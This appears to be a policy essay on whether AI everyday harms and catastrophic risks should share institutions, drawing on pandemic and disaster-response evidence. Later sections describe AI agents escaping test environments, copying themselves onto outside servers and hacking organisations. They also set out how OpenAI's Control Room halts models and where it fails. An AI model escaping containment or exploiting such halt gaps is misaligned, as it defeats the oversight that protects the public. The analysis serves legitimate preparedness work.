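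This supports the shared-capacity argument in that a function in regular use was the right foundation for the catastrophic version. But it also weakens the argument, because years of regular use did not produce the larger version without someone responsible for expanding the function.

### A function nobody had practised

Lockdown is the clearest example of a new function in either case. Public health officials had long isolated patients, but ordering a whole population to stay at home for months is a different task. The government's only pandemic strategy, written in 2011, relied on voluntary compliance and expected healthy people to carry on as normal. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist, told the inquiry that officials had "contrived" lockdown "in real time", with no guidelines on when to begin one.

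The Treasury also had not planned how to support people who could not work. The former finance minister George Osborne said that, as far as he knew, no Western treasury had planned for this, because nobody thought lockdowns were possible until China imposed one in 2020. Hallett accepted that the Treasury could not have prepared a detailed plan, but thought it could have worked out its main options in advance.

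The response created the need for this new function as much as the virus did. The country's economic output fell 25 percent between February and April 2020, and a government committee later attributed part of the fall to lockdown. Hallett used the term "domino effect" for cases where measures against one harm create others. She argued that officials should treat "whole-system" emergencies, which engage the entire government, as "a wholly different category" of risk. Responding to such an emergency can therefore create demands that nobody has met before.

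### Whether generic planning failed

Officials had believed that their influenza plan would also work for other diseases, and used the phrase "ready for flu, ready for anything". When Covid-19 arrived, the government virtually abandoned the plan. At first sight, this counts against FEMA's claim that a plan built around common tasks can work in an emergency that nobody foresaw.

All-hazards planners can fairly reply that the British built their plan around one hazard and assumed it would work for others. Katharine Hammond, who ran the secretariat for civil emergencies, defended the approach. She said nobody could plan for everything, so the system used risk assessment to identify capabilities and then adapted them. She thought her staff lacked the capacity to work through many pandemic scenarios. Hallett thought planners should have considered more than one, because recent outbreaks of two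 other coronaviruses had made a larger outbreak foreseeable, and relying on a single scenario had left them unaware of capabilities they would need.

Several witnesses concluded that the country needed more and better generic planning. Patrick Vallance, the government's former chief scientific adviser, told the inquiry that it was impossible to have a ready-made response to every eventuality, but that some "generic capabilities" mattered for all of them. Hallett came close to recommending that officials plan for the consequences that different emergencies share when she argued that risk assessment should focus less on causes and more on reducing harm, especially to vulnerable people. But she also wanted a range of scenarios for each risk, and plans for preventing emergencies as well as coping with them.

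### One body for the largest emergencies

Despite this criticism, Hallett recommended joint arrangements. Her ten recommendations, listed by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, include a single strategy for whole-system emergencies with a section on each type. This resembles FEMA's basic plan with hazard-specific additions. She also recommended an independent statutory body to advise ministers on preparedness, assess how ready the country is and say what capacities it needs.

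Hallett was grouping catastrophes with other catastrophes, so her proposal doesn't support bundling them with everyday harms. She wanted to stop giving each risk to one lead department, but only for whole-system emergencies. A pandemic affects borders, schools and public finances, and the health department can't give orders to the ministries responsible for them, so she wanted the Cabinet Office, which has the prime minister's authority behind it, to take charge. She did not propose that the people who deal with everyday emergencies should handle catastrophes as part of the same job, and the new body would not run a response.

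Her proposal therefore combines parts of both positions by applying the all-hazards approach across different catastrophes, while giving catastrophes their own leadership and oversight. An equivalent for AI might be one office that handles engineered pathogens, large cyberattacks and loss of control, while other regulators handle discrimination and fraud.

Hallett's reasons also reflect the worry that everyday business takes attention away from rare dangers. Health and social care were running close to or beyond capacity in normal times. Between 2009 and January 2020 the health department's research institute committed about £3.8 million, or roughly £380,000 a year, to "hibernated" studies, which scientists design in advance and start when an outbreak begins. The institute spends more than £1 billion a year. Hallett also agreed with engineers who had reviewed the government's methods that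 likelihood should not be the main basis for setting priorities, since ranking risks by likelihood pushes rare catastrophes down the list.

She did not conclude that everyday problems matter less. Years of poor health and widening inequality had left many people more vulnerable to Covid-19, and death rates were higher in deprived areas and among some ethnic minorities. Work on ordinary illness would have reduced the harm the pandemic did. This reason for attending to everyday harms is separate from the shared-capacity argument, because it depends on how badly a catastrophe would hurt people, not on whether responders share skills.

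Before Hallett reported, the government created the UK Health Security Agency in 2021, added more general pandemic scenarios to its risk assessment in 2022 and published a new biological security strategy in 2023. Hallett welcomed some of these changes but thought individual departments were still in charge of risks too large for them. A senior official also admitted that a broader 2022 resilience plan came with no new money. The government responded to Hallett's recommendations in January 2025 and sent the UK Covid-19 Inquiry progress updates in July 2025 and January 2026.

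### What the two positions dispute

Both sides can accept that catastrophes call for warning, medical care and coordination. On surge capacity, they disagree about whether a busy organisation will keep enough in reserve. British experience suggests that it often won't unless somebody makes it. But a separate organisation would also need money every year for people and equipment that mostly stand idle, and a government looking for savings could cut it just as easily. The danger of neglect is therefore a reason to protect the budget, but it only sometimes justifies creating a second organisation.

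The dispute over backup capacity is about what staff learn from routine work. Staff who investigate AI complaints every week will learn how to reach the companies concerned, but not how to reach them during an attack that has brought down the telephone network. They could learn that in exercises. Whether one organisation can handle both everyday harms and catastrophes then depends on whether it holds such exercises and acts on the results. That is easier to check than whether catastrophes differ "in kind".

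The distinct-capacity view is strongest for new functions, because daily work may teach nothing relevant to them. A joint organisation could still hire specialists and give them protected time, so a new function does not by itself require a separate institution. But the organisation cannot count on learning the skill through its ordinary work. How much this matters for AI depends on how many of the tasks in preventing and containing a catastrophe have no counterpart in work on everyday harms.

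## The argument for bundling AI risks, premise by premise

If catastrophes need some capacities that ordinary work does not build, it is not enough for supporters of bundling to show that the two kinds of AI risk look alike. Stated in full, the shared-capacity argument has four premises:

1. Everyday AI harms and catastrophic AI risk need mostly the same functions.
2. Sharing those functions costs less than building them twice.
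3. Capacity that people use every day will also serve in a catastrophe.
4. Bundling does not starve either task of money, staff or attention.

The conclusion is that governments and companies should bundle the two.

The second premise depends on the first, since two tasks with nothing in common can share little. The third is needed because a function can be part of ordinary work and still fail on a larger scale, as British contact tracing did. The fourth is needed because an organisation can be cheap to run and well practised and still neglect half its job.

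All four premises are matters of degree. They may hold for incident reports but not for research on pathogens, in which case the argument supports sharing only incident reports. The argument also assumes that bundling has no other large drawback. For example, two separate offices might catch each other's mistakes, while a single office that trusted the wrong company would trust it on both everyday harms and catastrophic risks.

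### Who wants a joined-up approach

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) defended a joint approach in reply to a *Nature* editorial that had urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Price saw no need to choose. He argued that regulators will have to deal with both kinds of risk, and that decisions about today's systems may limit people's later choices. He accepted that time and money are finite but thought this was a further reason for a joined-up approach, which would reduce "the risk of inefficient specialisation". He did not explain what specialisation wastes or how much.

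Two other philosophers, Harding and Kirk-Giannini, made a more detailed case in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025). They define AI safety as research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, whatever the size of the harm. They want researchers who study bias and researchers who study catastrophe to publish in the same places, and politicians to hear from both. They also think AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. Most of this concerns a research field, whereas a regulator has cases to close and a budget to defend, so someone could accept their definition and still want two regulators.

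Harding and Kirk-Giannini also describe the view they oppose, that AI safety is mainly or only about catastrophic harm from future systems. One of their examples is the AI Alignment Forum, a website for researchers, whose founders said that powerful AI with the wrong goals may pose the greatest risk civilisation has ever faced. People who define the field this way do not necessarily want a separate institution for it. The best reason for wanting one is that catastrophic risk might get lower priority in a merged field, an objection Harding and Kirk-Giannini raise against their own position.

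The two kinds of risk may also be causally linked. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, argue that existing AI could make other catastrophes more likely, for instance by feeding an arms race between states. This possible link gives the two groups of specialists a reason to talk to each other, but not necessarily to share an office.

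### Whether the functions are mostly the same

Harding and Kirk-Giannini give a good example of overlap. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training data contained such text, so a developer can reduce both by filtering the data. They argue that the central technical methods, such as training a model on human preferences or studying its internal workings, are "largely agnostic to the kinds of risks" in question.

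The main objection is that work on catastrophic AI risk is mostly prevention. GAO found complete overlap between terrorism and other disasters in response and recovery, but none in prevention. If hiring software discriminates, a regulator can order the company to compensate the applicants and repair the software, which will benefit later applicants. But repairing a model that helped design a pathogen comes too late once the pathogen has spread around the world. Price made a similar point about new risks in general: "we don't have the luxury of learning by trial and error".

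A high count of shared functions can therefore mislead, as an invented example shows. Suppose that preventing a certain catastrophe takes ten functions, and that all ten must work. An office shares eight of them with its everyday business and performs them well, so each works with a probability of 0.95. The other two have no everyday use. They might be judging whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, and stopping thieves from copying the model. The office neglects both, so each works with a probability of only 0.2. If the functions succeed or fail independently, the chance that all ten work is

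0.95⁸ × 0.2² ≈ 0.027,

or under 3 percent. The office shares 80 percent of its functions, about the same proportion that DHS officials reported for emergency tasks, and it would still almost certainly fail. Perfecting all eight shared functions would raise its chance only to 4 percent. Raising the two neglected ones to 0.9 would raise it to about 54 percent.

This is because the probabilities multiply. Raising one function's chance of success from 0.2 to 0.9 makes overall success four and a half times as likely, whereas raising one from 0.95 to 1 makes it only about 5% more likely. In everyday work, by contrast, staff who mishandle one complaint can still handle the next one well. An average or a count is therefore a reasonable guide to everyday performance, but not to whether the office will prevent a catastrophe.

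The example is deliberately harsh because it requires all ten functions to work, whereas real defences often come in layers. If either of the two neglected functions were enough on its own, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.8², or 0.36, and the office's overall chance of success would be about 24 percent. The example also doesn't show a need for a second organisation, since a joint office could spend its next dollar on the two neglected functions.

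Supporters of bundling can reply that prevention has shared parts too. An inspector checking a model for bias and one checking whether it gives help with weapons both need access to the model, records of how the company trained it and perhaps the power to delay its release. Both can use an audit. Harding and Kirk-Giannini add to the list of shared measures filters on what users type and what the model answers, and red-teaming, in which testers pose as ill-intentioned users.

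This reply is stronger for AI than for bombs and earthquakes, since nobody can prevent an earthquake. People cause both kinds of AI harm, often by using products from the same few companies, so GAO's figure of zero probably understates how much preventive work AI regulators could share.

But access to a model is useful only to someone who knows what to look for. An auditor with expertise in employment law could read every record a company holds and not recognise a dangerous laboratory method. Some tests are also designed to detect whether a model pursues goals of its own across many situations, which is seldom at issue in a discrimination complaint. Harding and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge that traditional safety engineering has no analogue for harms from autonomous AI. The first premise is therefore most plausible for inspection powers, records and much of the response to incidents, and least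 plausible for the specialist judgement that prevention may depend on.

### When sharing saves money

Economists say that there are economies of scope when producing two things together costs less than producing the same amounts separately. If E is a given amount of work on everyday harms and K a given amount of work on catastrophic risk, the condition is

C(E, K) < C(E) + C(K),

where C stands for cost. The usual measure of the saving divides it by the joint cost:

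[C(E) + C(K) − C(E, K)] / C(E, K).

Suppose that an office for everyday AI harms and an office for catastrophic AI risk would each need to spend $4 million a year on computer systems, legal preparation and agreements with AI companies. The everyday office would spend another $6 million on its own specialists, and the catastrophic risk office another $2 million, for totals of $10 million and $6 million. A joint office could do the same work for $12 million because it would buy the common part only once. The saving is $4 million, which is a third of the joint cost, or a quarter of what the separate offices would cost.

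The saving depends on what the common $4 million pays for. Two teams can search one incident database at the same time, but a lawyer who is busy with a privacy case can't also work on a bioweapons case. If the $4 million paid entirely for staff who were already fully occupied, the joint office would need twice as many of them, and its cost would return to $16 million. The saving would also vanish if the joint office had to spend $4 million on extra managers to settle disputes over priorities. Security rules could have the same effect. Staff who handle information about pathogens may need vetting and a guarded building, and a joint office that applied those rules to everyone would also have to pay to vet the people who answer complaints about chatbots.

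A lower budget alone does not prove economies of scope, since the formula compares the cost of doing the same work. An office that stops holding exercises for a catastrophe spends less because it is doing less work.

Two agencies can also get much of the saving without merging, for example by contracting to share a database or a testing laboratory. Economies of scope are thus a better argument for sharing functions than for sharing an institution. Price gives no figures for the waste he fears, and Carter's estimate of what FEMA would save was only a forecast. Sharing would plausibly save something, but neither Price nor Carter gives a reason to expect a saving as large as a third.

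### Nigeria's polio centre and Ebola

The third premise, that daily capacity will serve in a catastrophe, has more evidence, and the best example is Nigeria's response to Ebola. On 20 July 2014, when the disease was already spreading through three other West African countries, a man with Ebola flew from Liberia to Lagos, a city of 21 million people. He may have exposed 72 others at the airport and a private hospital. Nigerian officials opened an emergency centre three days after he arrived. *Ebola Virus Disease Outbreak* (Shuaib, Gunnala and colleagues, 2014) reports 20 cases and eight deaths by late September. The World Health Organization declared the country free of the disease within 93 days of the man's arrival.

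The officials were quick partly because they had a model to copy. Since October 2012 Nigeria had run its campaign against polio from an emergency operations centre, using a form of the incident command system. The government kept the polio centre and set up a new Ebola centre beside it. The polio centre's deputy manager took charge of the new centre and brought several colleagues along. They kept a list of every task agreed at a meeting, with the person responsible and the due date.

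*The Role of the Polio Program Infrastructure in Response to Ebola* (Vaz, Mkanda and colleagues, 2016) describes what else carried over. Polio workers already searched communities for children with sudden paralysis, and they now searched for people who had met an Ebola patient. They had tracked vaccination teams in northern Nigeria by mobile phone, and the Ebola centre adapted the method to record visits to contacts. Staff who had practised persuading reluctant families to allow medical samples used the same skill on contacts who refused to cooperate. More than 150 tracers made about 18,500 visits in person to follow 892 contacts, and they lost track of only one.

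The polio programme helped much less with treating Ebola patients. An isolation ward opened late because too few Nigerian health workers were willing to staff it. They had no training in Ebola care, and they knew that the disease had killed many of their colleagues abroad. The delay was dangerous because tracing contacts achieves little without a safe place to treat those who fall ill. Money also came slowly, and communities in Rivers State, where the virus had spread, resisted having a treatment centre nearby. The response resembled the ten-function example in that the shared functions were good, but a weak one could have made the rest ineffective.

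The Nigerian case is limited evidence because the two accounts come mainly from staff of the organisations that ran the response, who had reason to think well of it, and neither compares Nigeria with a country that lacked a polio programme. Nigeria also had some luck. Doctors at the private hospital suspected Ebola and isolated the first patient, a laboratory in Lagos could test for it, and investigators traced every later case back to him.

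The outbreak was also not a catastrophe in Quarantelli's sense, because Lagos kept functioning throughout. It is better evidence that existing capacity can prevent a catastrophe than that it can handle one, which helps supporters of bundling, since their case is weakest on prevention. But polio and Ebola are both infectious diseases, and tracing contacts is much the same job for either. A biased hiring tool and an engineered pathogen have much less in common. The polio centre was also an emergency programme with a single goal and strong political support, and few complaint offices are like it.

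Lending staff to the Ebola response does not seem to have ruined the work on polio. All five of WHO's polio staff in Lagos helped, and 25 more came from other states. According to *The role of polio emergency operations centers*, Nigeria's cases of wild polio fell from 122 in 2012 to none in 2015, although officials confirmed in 2016 that the virus had been spreading undetected. Nigeria kept using the polio centre's staff and facilities in other outbreaks until 2019.

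### Preparedness scores and Covid-19

Covid-19 allows a test across many more countries. The Global Health Security Index, first published in October 2019, scores 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their general ability to deal with infectious disease. Its six categories cover prevention, detection, response, the health system, compliance with international norms, and a "risk environment" that includes government effectiveness. Many of the capacities it measures, such as laboratories and clinics, are in use every day. If they also help in a catastrophe, countries with high scores should have lost fewer people.

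Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared preparedness scores with death rates in the United Kingdom and the larger countries of the European Union. Early in the pandemic the correlation was +0.52, so better-prepared countries tended to have higher death rates. By July 2021 it had reversed to −0.55.

The most prominent negative result comes from *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022), which compared 177 countries from January 2020 to September 2021. The study adjusted each country's infection rate for conditions such as season, altitude and income, and its death rate among infected people for age, obesity, smoking and other risks. It concluded that 12 measures of preparedness were "not meaningfully associated" with either adjusted rate.

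Trust was a better predictor, with fewer infections in countries where people trusted one another and their government. Bollyky and colleagues estimated that, if the relationship is causal, raising trust between people everywhere to at least Denmark's level might have prevented about 40 percent of infections. This finding is slightly awkward for anyone designing an AI regulator, because two offices cannot share trust the way they share a database. An office that handles everyday complaints well might earn some trust, but the study did not test that.

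Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index*, reached a different conclusion by measuring deaths differently. They used excess deaths, the number above normal, because many countries had failed to identify most of their Covid-19 deaths. They divided each country's excess deaths by the number it would have had if people of each age had died of Covid-19 at the American rate. A ratio of 1 matches the United States, and the world average was about 1.8. Across 183 countries, the correlation between preparedness scores and excess death rates was +0.11 before this adjustment for age and −0.39 after it. After adjusting for national income as well, a preparedness score five points higher was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower (95 percent confidence interval 0.08 to 0.35).

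This result disappeared when the researchers used estimates of excess deaths from WHO or The Economist, which rely more on the deaths that countries reported. The estimates that did produce the result came from the same institute that supplied Bollyky and colleagues, so the two teams disagreed while using closely related data. Some of the researchers on the 2023 study also worked at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which co-publishes the index, according to the GHS Index website's announcement of the findings.

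A second study, *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues, 2024), explains that well-prepared countries looked so bad in the early comparisons because they had counted more of their dead. The researchers estimated that rich countries had reported about 75 percent of their Covid-19 deaths and countries in sub-Saharan Africa about 9 percent. After correcting for underreporting and age, they found that a preparedness score 10 percent higher was associated with a death rate 15.7 percent lower in the first 100 days after a country's first case. At 300 days the difference was 10.3 percent, with an uncertainty interval that reached zero.

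Wealth is the harder problem, because rich countries have both higher scores and many other advantages. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) covers 59 countries from 2020 to 2024. In the first two years, higher scores went with lower excess mortality across the whole group. When advanced and emerging economies were analysed separately, the relationship weakened and in most years was no longer statistically significant. Jang, Choi and colleagues concluded that the index may mostly indicate a country's general strength. But splitting 59 countries into two groups makes a modest effect hard to detect, and the sample contained few poor countries.

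The link between index scores and deaths also varied with geography. In *The Global Health Security Index*, Boyd, Baker and Wilson found that a score ten points higher predicted 26.7 fewer deaths per 100,000 people across 142 non-island countries and territories. They found no such relationship across 47 island countries and territories, probably because islands could close their borders and keep the virus out whatever their score.

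In *Countries' progress towards Global Health Security (GHS) increased health systems resilience*, Headley, Kim and Tozan (2025) looked at routine childhood vaccination during the pandemic rather than Covid-19 deaths. They compared changes in coverage between 22 countries that scored 57 or more for health security and 169 that scored less, and estimated that a high score had prevented a fall of 0.91 percentage points a year. They tried several cutoffs and chose the lowest at which an effect appeared, which makes a chance finding more likely. Nineteen of the 22 high-scoring countries were also rich. Still, the study illustrates how a catastrophe can interrupt ordinary services, and how preparing for one may protect the people who need them.

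The 2023 study's detailed results are more relevant to bundling than its overall scores. Deaths had a correlation of −0.60 with government effectiveness and −0.41 with the capacity of clinics and hospitals, but only −0.03 with emergency response operations. This seems to support the third premise, since running a competent government and a good clinic is everyday work. But these simple correlations don't adjust for income, so they may again reflect only that rich countries did better.

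On balance, the later studies make it likely that general capacity helped somewhat, but they can't separate the size of its effect from the effect of wealth. None of them measured how often a country had used its capacities before the pandemic, so they test the value of practice only indirectly. The United Kingdom was among the 22 high scorers despite its trouble with contact tracing, which shows that a country can have a good general score and still have a serious gap in one function.

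### What would show that bundling starves a task

The fourth premise is that both tasks in a joint organisation will keep the money, staff and authority they need. Either task can lose these to the other. Present harms may draw resources away from catastrophic risk because people complain about them every day and expect an answer, while the possible victims of a future catastrophe do not. Or a minister who fears mass deaths may move the fraud investigators to work on pathogens.

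This premise is in tension with the claim about cost. A joint office saves money by using the same staff for both tasks, but managers can then move those staff when one task becomes urgent. The office can forbid managers to reassign a team, but it then has to hire others for the work that team might have done, and it loses part of the saving.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer the worry about catastrophic risk by saying that a merged field would judge every project on its merits. Work on catastrophe would lose its automatic priority but would still come first if it reduced harm the most, which they suspect it would not. Price holds that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously, and he thinks the probabilities people have claimed for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". Two supporters of a joined-up approach might therefore run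 the same office in nearly opposite ways, since the decision about priorities would be postponed and left to whoever manages the budget.

Judging projects on their merits may also favour work on everyday harms. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that technical work is much easier to do and to assess on systems that already exist, and they take this as a reason not to restrict the field to future catastrophes. But for the same reason, a manager who wants visible results will tend to choose projects on everyday harms, even if work on catastrophe would do more good.

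A team can also lose its influence while keeping its budget. Price recalls the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather had damaged its seals. Engineers at the company that supplied the boosters had warned against launching in the cold. Their managers first agreed, then overruled them under pressure from NASA, so the warning failed even though the company had asked the right specialists the right question. A joint AI office could likewise employ excellent experts on catastrophic risk and overrule them whenever their advice would delay its other work.

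Testing the premise would require deciding in advance what each task needs. For catastrophic risk, this might be a minimum number of specialists in post and exercises held each year. For everyday harms, it might be a maximum wait for a decision and a minimum share of complaints that staff investigate. The premise would be seriously weakened if joint organisations repeatedly failed to meet these standards on one task while comparable separate organisations met them. The comparison is essential because separate offices can lose their budgets too. One bad case would not be enough, since the manager might have been at fault rather than the arrangement.

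If evidence showed that joint organisations succeed only when a law protects each team's staff and money, it would support creating one institution with two budgets. That is a narrower conclusion than the shared-capacity argument draws, and the arrangement would probably save less than a full merger.

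## Emergency response to an AI incident

The shared-capacity argument should be strongest for emergency response. GAO classed every response capability as common to terrorism and other disasters, and Nigeria's Ebola centre worked well largely because its staff had already run a polio centre. If the argument is weak even for emergency response, it is unlikely to hold for prevention.

### An incident from detection to recovery

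Suppose an AI company is testing how well an agent finds security flaws. The agent escapes its test environment, copies itself to a cloud company's servers and disrupts the computers that dispatch ambulances in several cities. Nothing this severe has happened, but the beginning is realistic. As Johnson reported in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed that summer that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations.

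The dispatchers see frozen screens and call their computer staff, as they would for any failure. Around the same time, the AI company's monitors may flag odd behaviour by the agent. Somebody then has to realise that both problems are part of the same incident. Microsoft warns in its guidance on AI incidents that standard security monitoring misses some signs of trouble, such as unusual patterns in a model's output. It also warns that investigators may never isolate a single defect.

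Next, someone has to declare an emergency, call people in and settle who is in charge. These response-generated demands are much the same as after a flood, and California already requires AI developers to report serious incidents to its Office of Emergency Services. The difficulty is knowing when to start. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study for the research institute RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear threshold at which loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Officials facing a flood can act on a river gauge reading, but an AI company may have only a strange log file to go on, as well as a commercial reason to wait.

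The company can stop the agent on its own computers, but to stop the copies it has to reach the cloud company, work out which accounts are running the model and get them shut down, perhaps in another country and in the middle of the night. Meanwhile, without needing to know anything about AI, the ambulance services switch to telephones and paper, neighbouring services take some of the calls, and officials tell the public how to get help.

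Technicians can restore the dispatch system from backups in the usual way, but a surviving copy of the agent might break in again. After a flood, anyone can see that the water has gone down, but an agent that has gone quiet may still be active somewhere that nobody is watching.

| Function | Shared or particular to AI | Practice from everyday AI harms |
|---|---|---|
| Alerting and coordinating responders | Shared | Some, on a small scale |
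| Informing the public | Shared | Some |
| Restoring services | Shared | Little |
| Halting a model | Particular to AI | Some, on the company's own products |
| Reaching computing providers | Mostly particular to AI | Little |
| Tracing copies of a model | Particular to AI | Almost none |
| Judging whether a model is still acting | Particular to AI | Almost none |

People who respond to cyberattacks do work much like the last four functions. They call hosting companies, hunt for copies of malicious software and check whether an intruder has left. A government starting from nothing would do better to recruit cyberattack responders than flood planners.

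The right-hand column matters more for bundling, because a function can be particular to AI and still get regular use on everyday harms. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, give the example of Google, which suspended its Gemini model's ability to generate images of people in February 2024 after a problem with the content. Conversely, many emergencies require restoring an ambulance service, which staff who investigate biased hiring software never do. Emergency services should keep that job whether or not a government bundles AI risks.

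Many everyday AI harms are not emergencies. Discrimination, for example, usually comes to light slowly, through complaints and statistics. An investigator who handles discrimination cases learns whom to call at a company but gets no practice at acting within the hour. Fraud investigators get more practice at acting quickly, because they may have to freeze a payment the same day.

The balance would be different again if someone used a model to make a pathogen. By the time people fell ill, halting the model would do little for them, and hospitals and contact tracers would do nearly all the work. The all-hazards approach would therefore be very useful, but an office for AI complaints could add very little.

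### Halting a model

The best-documented example of a specialised capacity is a system that OpenAI described in November 2026. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system tracks every research job that runs a model and can halt the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

The Chinese news site 凤凰网 described how Control Room stops a training job in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). A monitoring model checks the reasoning and actions of the model in training. If it detects a serious problem, the monitoring system sends the job's ID to Control Room, which marks the job as stopped. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks the job's permission and refuses. The refusal can be delayed by up to 35 seconds because the software stores permissions briefly before rechecking them, and OpenAI is trying to remove this delay.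 If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the software refuses all such requests until Control Room is working again.

OpenAI had good reason to want a dependable halt mechanism, because its kill switch failed when one of its research models escaped from a restricted training environment on 20 September 2026. The model got out through a gap in the filter on internet addresses, TechSpot reported in *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

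The 35 seconds start when a person or monitoring system decides to act, so they don't include the time it takes to notice the problem. The method also works only on computers that request permission from Control Room, so it couldn't stop a copy on a stranger's server or a model that its developer had published for anyone to download. In the ambulance example, Control Room could stop the original agent but none of the copies.

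Control Room covers OpenAI's research jobs, while the company's public products have separate emergency arrangements. Everyday harms come mostly from the products, so even within one company, suspending a product that gives unsafe advice may not test the system that would stop a dangerous model in training. But OpenAI doesn't have to wait for an everyday harm to practice, because it can stop a harmless research job at any time and measure how long the shutdown takes.

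### What US agencies borrowed from cybersecurity

In October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published advice on escaped agents. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The advice is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents.

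The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. In an ordinary cybersecurity incident, a computer system or its data is the target, whereas in a control incident the AI system is the source. An agent that hacks another company causes both kinds of incident, but one that makes an unauthorised payment may cause only a control incident.

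This definition is based on an incident's cause rather than its size. An unauthorised purchase and an attack on a power grid could both qualify, and the agencies want companies to score severity and track near misses. To that extent, they handle small and large harms together. But the definition excludes a terrorist getting a model's help with a pathogen, because the terrorist instructed the model. It also excludes hiring software that discriminates while doing the task its operator set.

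The overlap with ordinary cybersecurity is large. The agencies list ten technical controls under their first practice. They cite NIST's general cybersecurity framework for eight of them and NIST's general guide to incident response for a ninth. The tenth, giving agents clear instructions about the limits of their task, has no such reference.

This count has the same weakness as GAO's, because the headings are broad. The agencies want companies to find and restrict any channel for copying a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They cite general items on assessing risk and protecting networks, but a good network engineer may not know where such channels are. The agencies also warn companies to expect agents to frequently find and exploit security weaknesses, which an ordinary faulty program does not search for.

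Companies and governments elsewhere have built on cybersecurity in the same way. Microsoft tells responders that most of the fundamentals still hold, such as containing the problem first and communicating openly, though AI can produce thousands of harmful outputs before a person reviews one. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) intends its guidance partly for existing computer security teams. In-Q-Tel (2026), which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, runs exercises on AI failures. In one, a data scientist finds bias in a tool for spotting faked videos, and the video in question could have grave geopolitical consequences. This exercise slightly supports bundling, because bias is usually an everyday harm but here contributes to an international crisis.

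NIST's plans are less clearly integrated. According to NIST (2026), the keynote talk at a May 2026 workshop was to cover fraud, cyberattacks, privacy harm and discrimination together. Yet NIST proposed one workstream for cyberattacks on AI and another for misuse and malfunction. The second was to concentrate on harm to national security and public safety, so it could easily leave out discrimination. Every emergency also requires someone to settle who does what, and nobody has yet done so for AI. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin about the findings, lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the federal government's preferred term for AI.)

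CISA's position is also unclear. Geller (2026) reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that the agency had no visible part in the government's newest AI security project, but less than two weeks later it helped write the October practices. If CISA is poorly placed in government, its expertise could be hard to use, as Quarantelli thought FEMA's was during Katrina.

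Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the practices leave people harmed by an escaped agent exposed. The agencies recommend coordinating with affected parties and providing channels for outsiders to report incidents, but all of this is voluntary. The break-in at Australia's Medicare portal, which OpenAI took months to disclose, lends the criticism some support. A faster halt would not have shortened that delay, because the failure was in notifying the victim, one of the most ordinary tasks in any emergency.

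### China's emergency plan

China includes AI in its general emergency planning. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, infectious diseases and network data security as areas that require monitoring and prevention. Zhang and colleagues read this as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic AI risks. The listing is fairly weak evidence, since "AI security" could equally refer to a data leak or to loss of control over a model. Stronger evidence is that TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, acknowledges the risks of both weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control in its AI safety framework.

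China's Emergency Response Law divides emergency management into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and warning, response and rescue, and rebuilding. Officials were already using these phases for natural disasters, severe accidents and disease outbreaks when TC260 applied them to generative AI services. TC260 drafted its guidelines in December 2024 and issued them in September 2025.

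The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. TC260 drew the categories from an existing national standard for cybersecurity incidents. The guidelines cover many concerns, including AI-generated cyberattacks, tampering with models and hidden backdoors. TC260 recommends that companies automatically monitor their models' inputs and outputs in real time, and that they assess their own response after an emergency.

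This is close to an all-hazards plan for AI, with one procedure for incidents of every size. Chinese authorities used similar functions in early 2026, when technology companies and local governments quickly adopted an AI agent called OpenClaw. The national computer emergency team warned that the agent could misinterpret instructions and delete emails or important business data. Regulators restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned companies, and an industry alliance told organisations to watch for abnormal behaviour and stop it at once. This was useful practice at issuing warnings and limiting access, although nobody had to contain an agent that was spreading by itself.

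Zhang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that Chinese rules mainly target harmful content and security problems, and that preparation for catastrophes remains underdeveloped. Chinese testing standards have a similar emphasis. Opponents of bundling would predict this result, but it may instead reflect the government's priorities. Zhang and colleagues also cite an Asia Society analysis that the Chinese government's main concern is control of information. A government with that priority might have given a separate office for catastrophic risk just as little to do.

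They propose requiring developers to maintain frontier safety policies, in which a company states which dangerous abilities it will test for, what result would cross a threshold, and what safeguards it would then add. Zhang and colleagues fit these policies into the first two Chinese phases and say they are more interested in fire-resistant building codes than in fire escapes. For the later phases they suggest suspending access to dangerous models, asking computing providers to cut off models that are spreading, and holding reviews that look for failures without assigning blame.

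### Why companies prepare less for response

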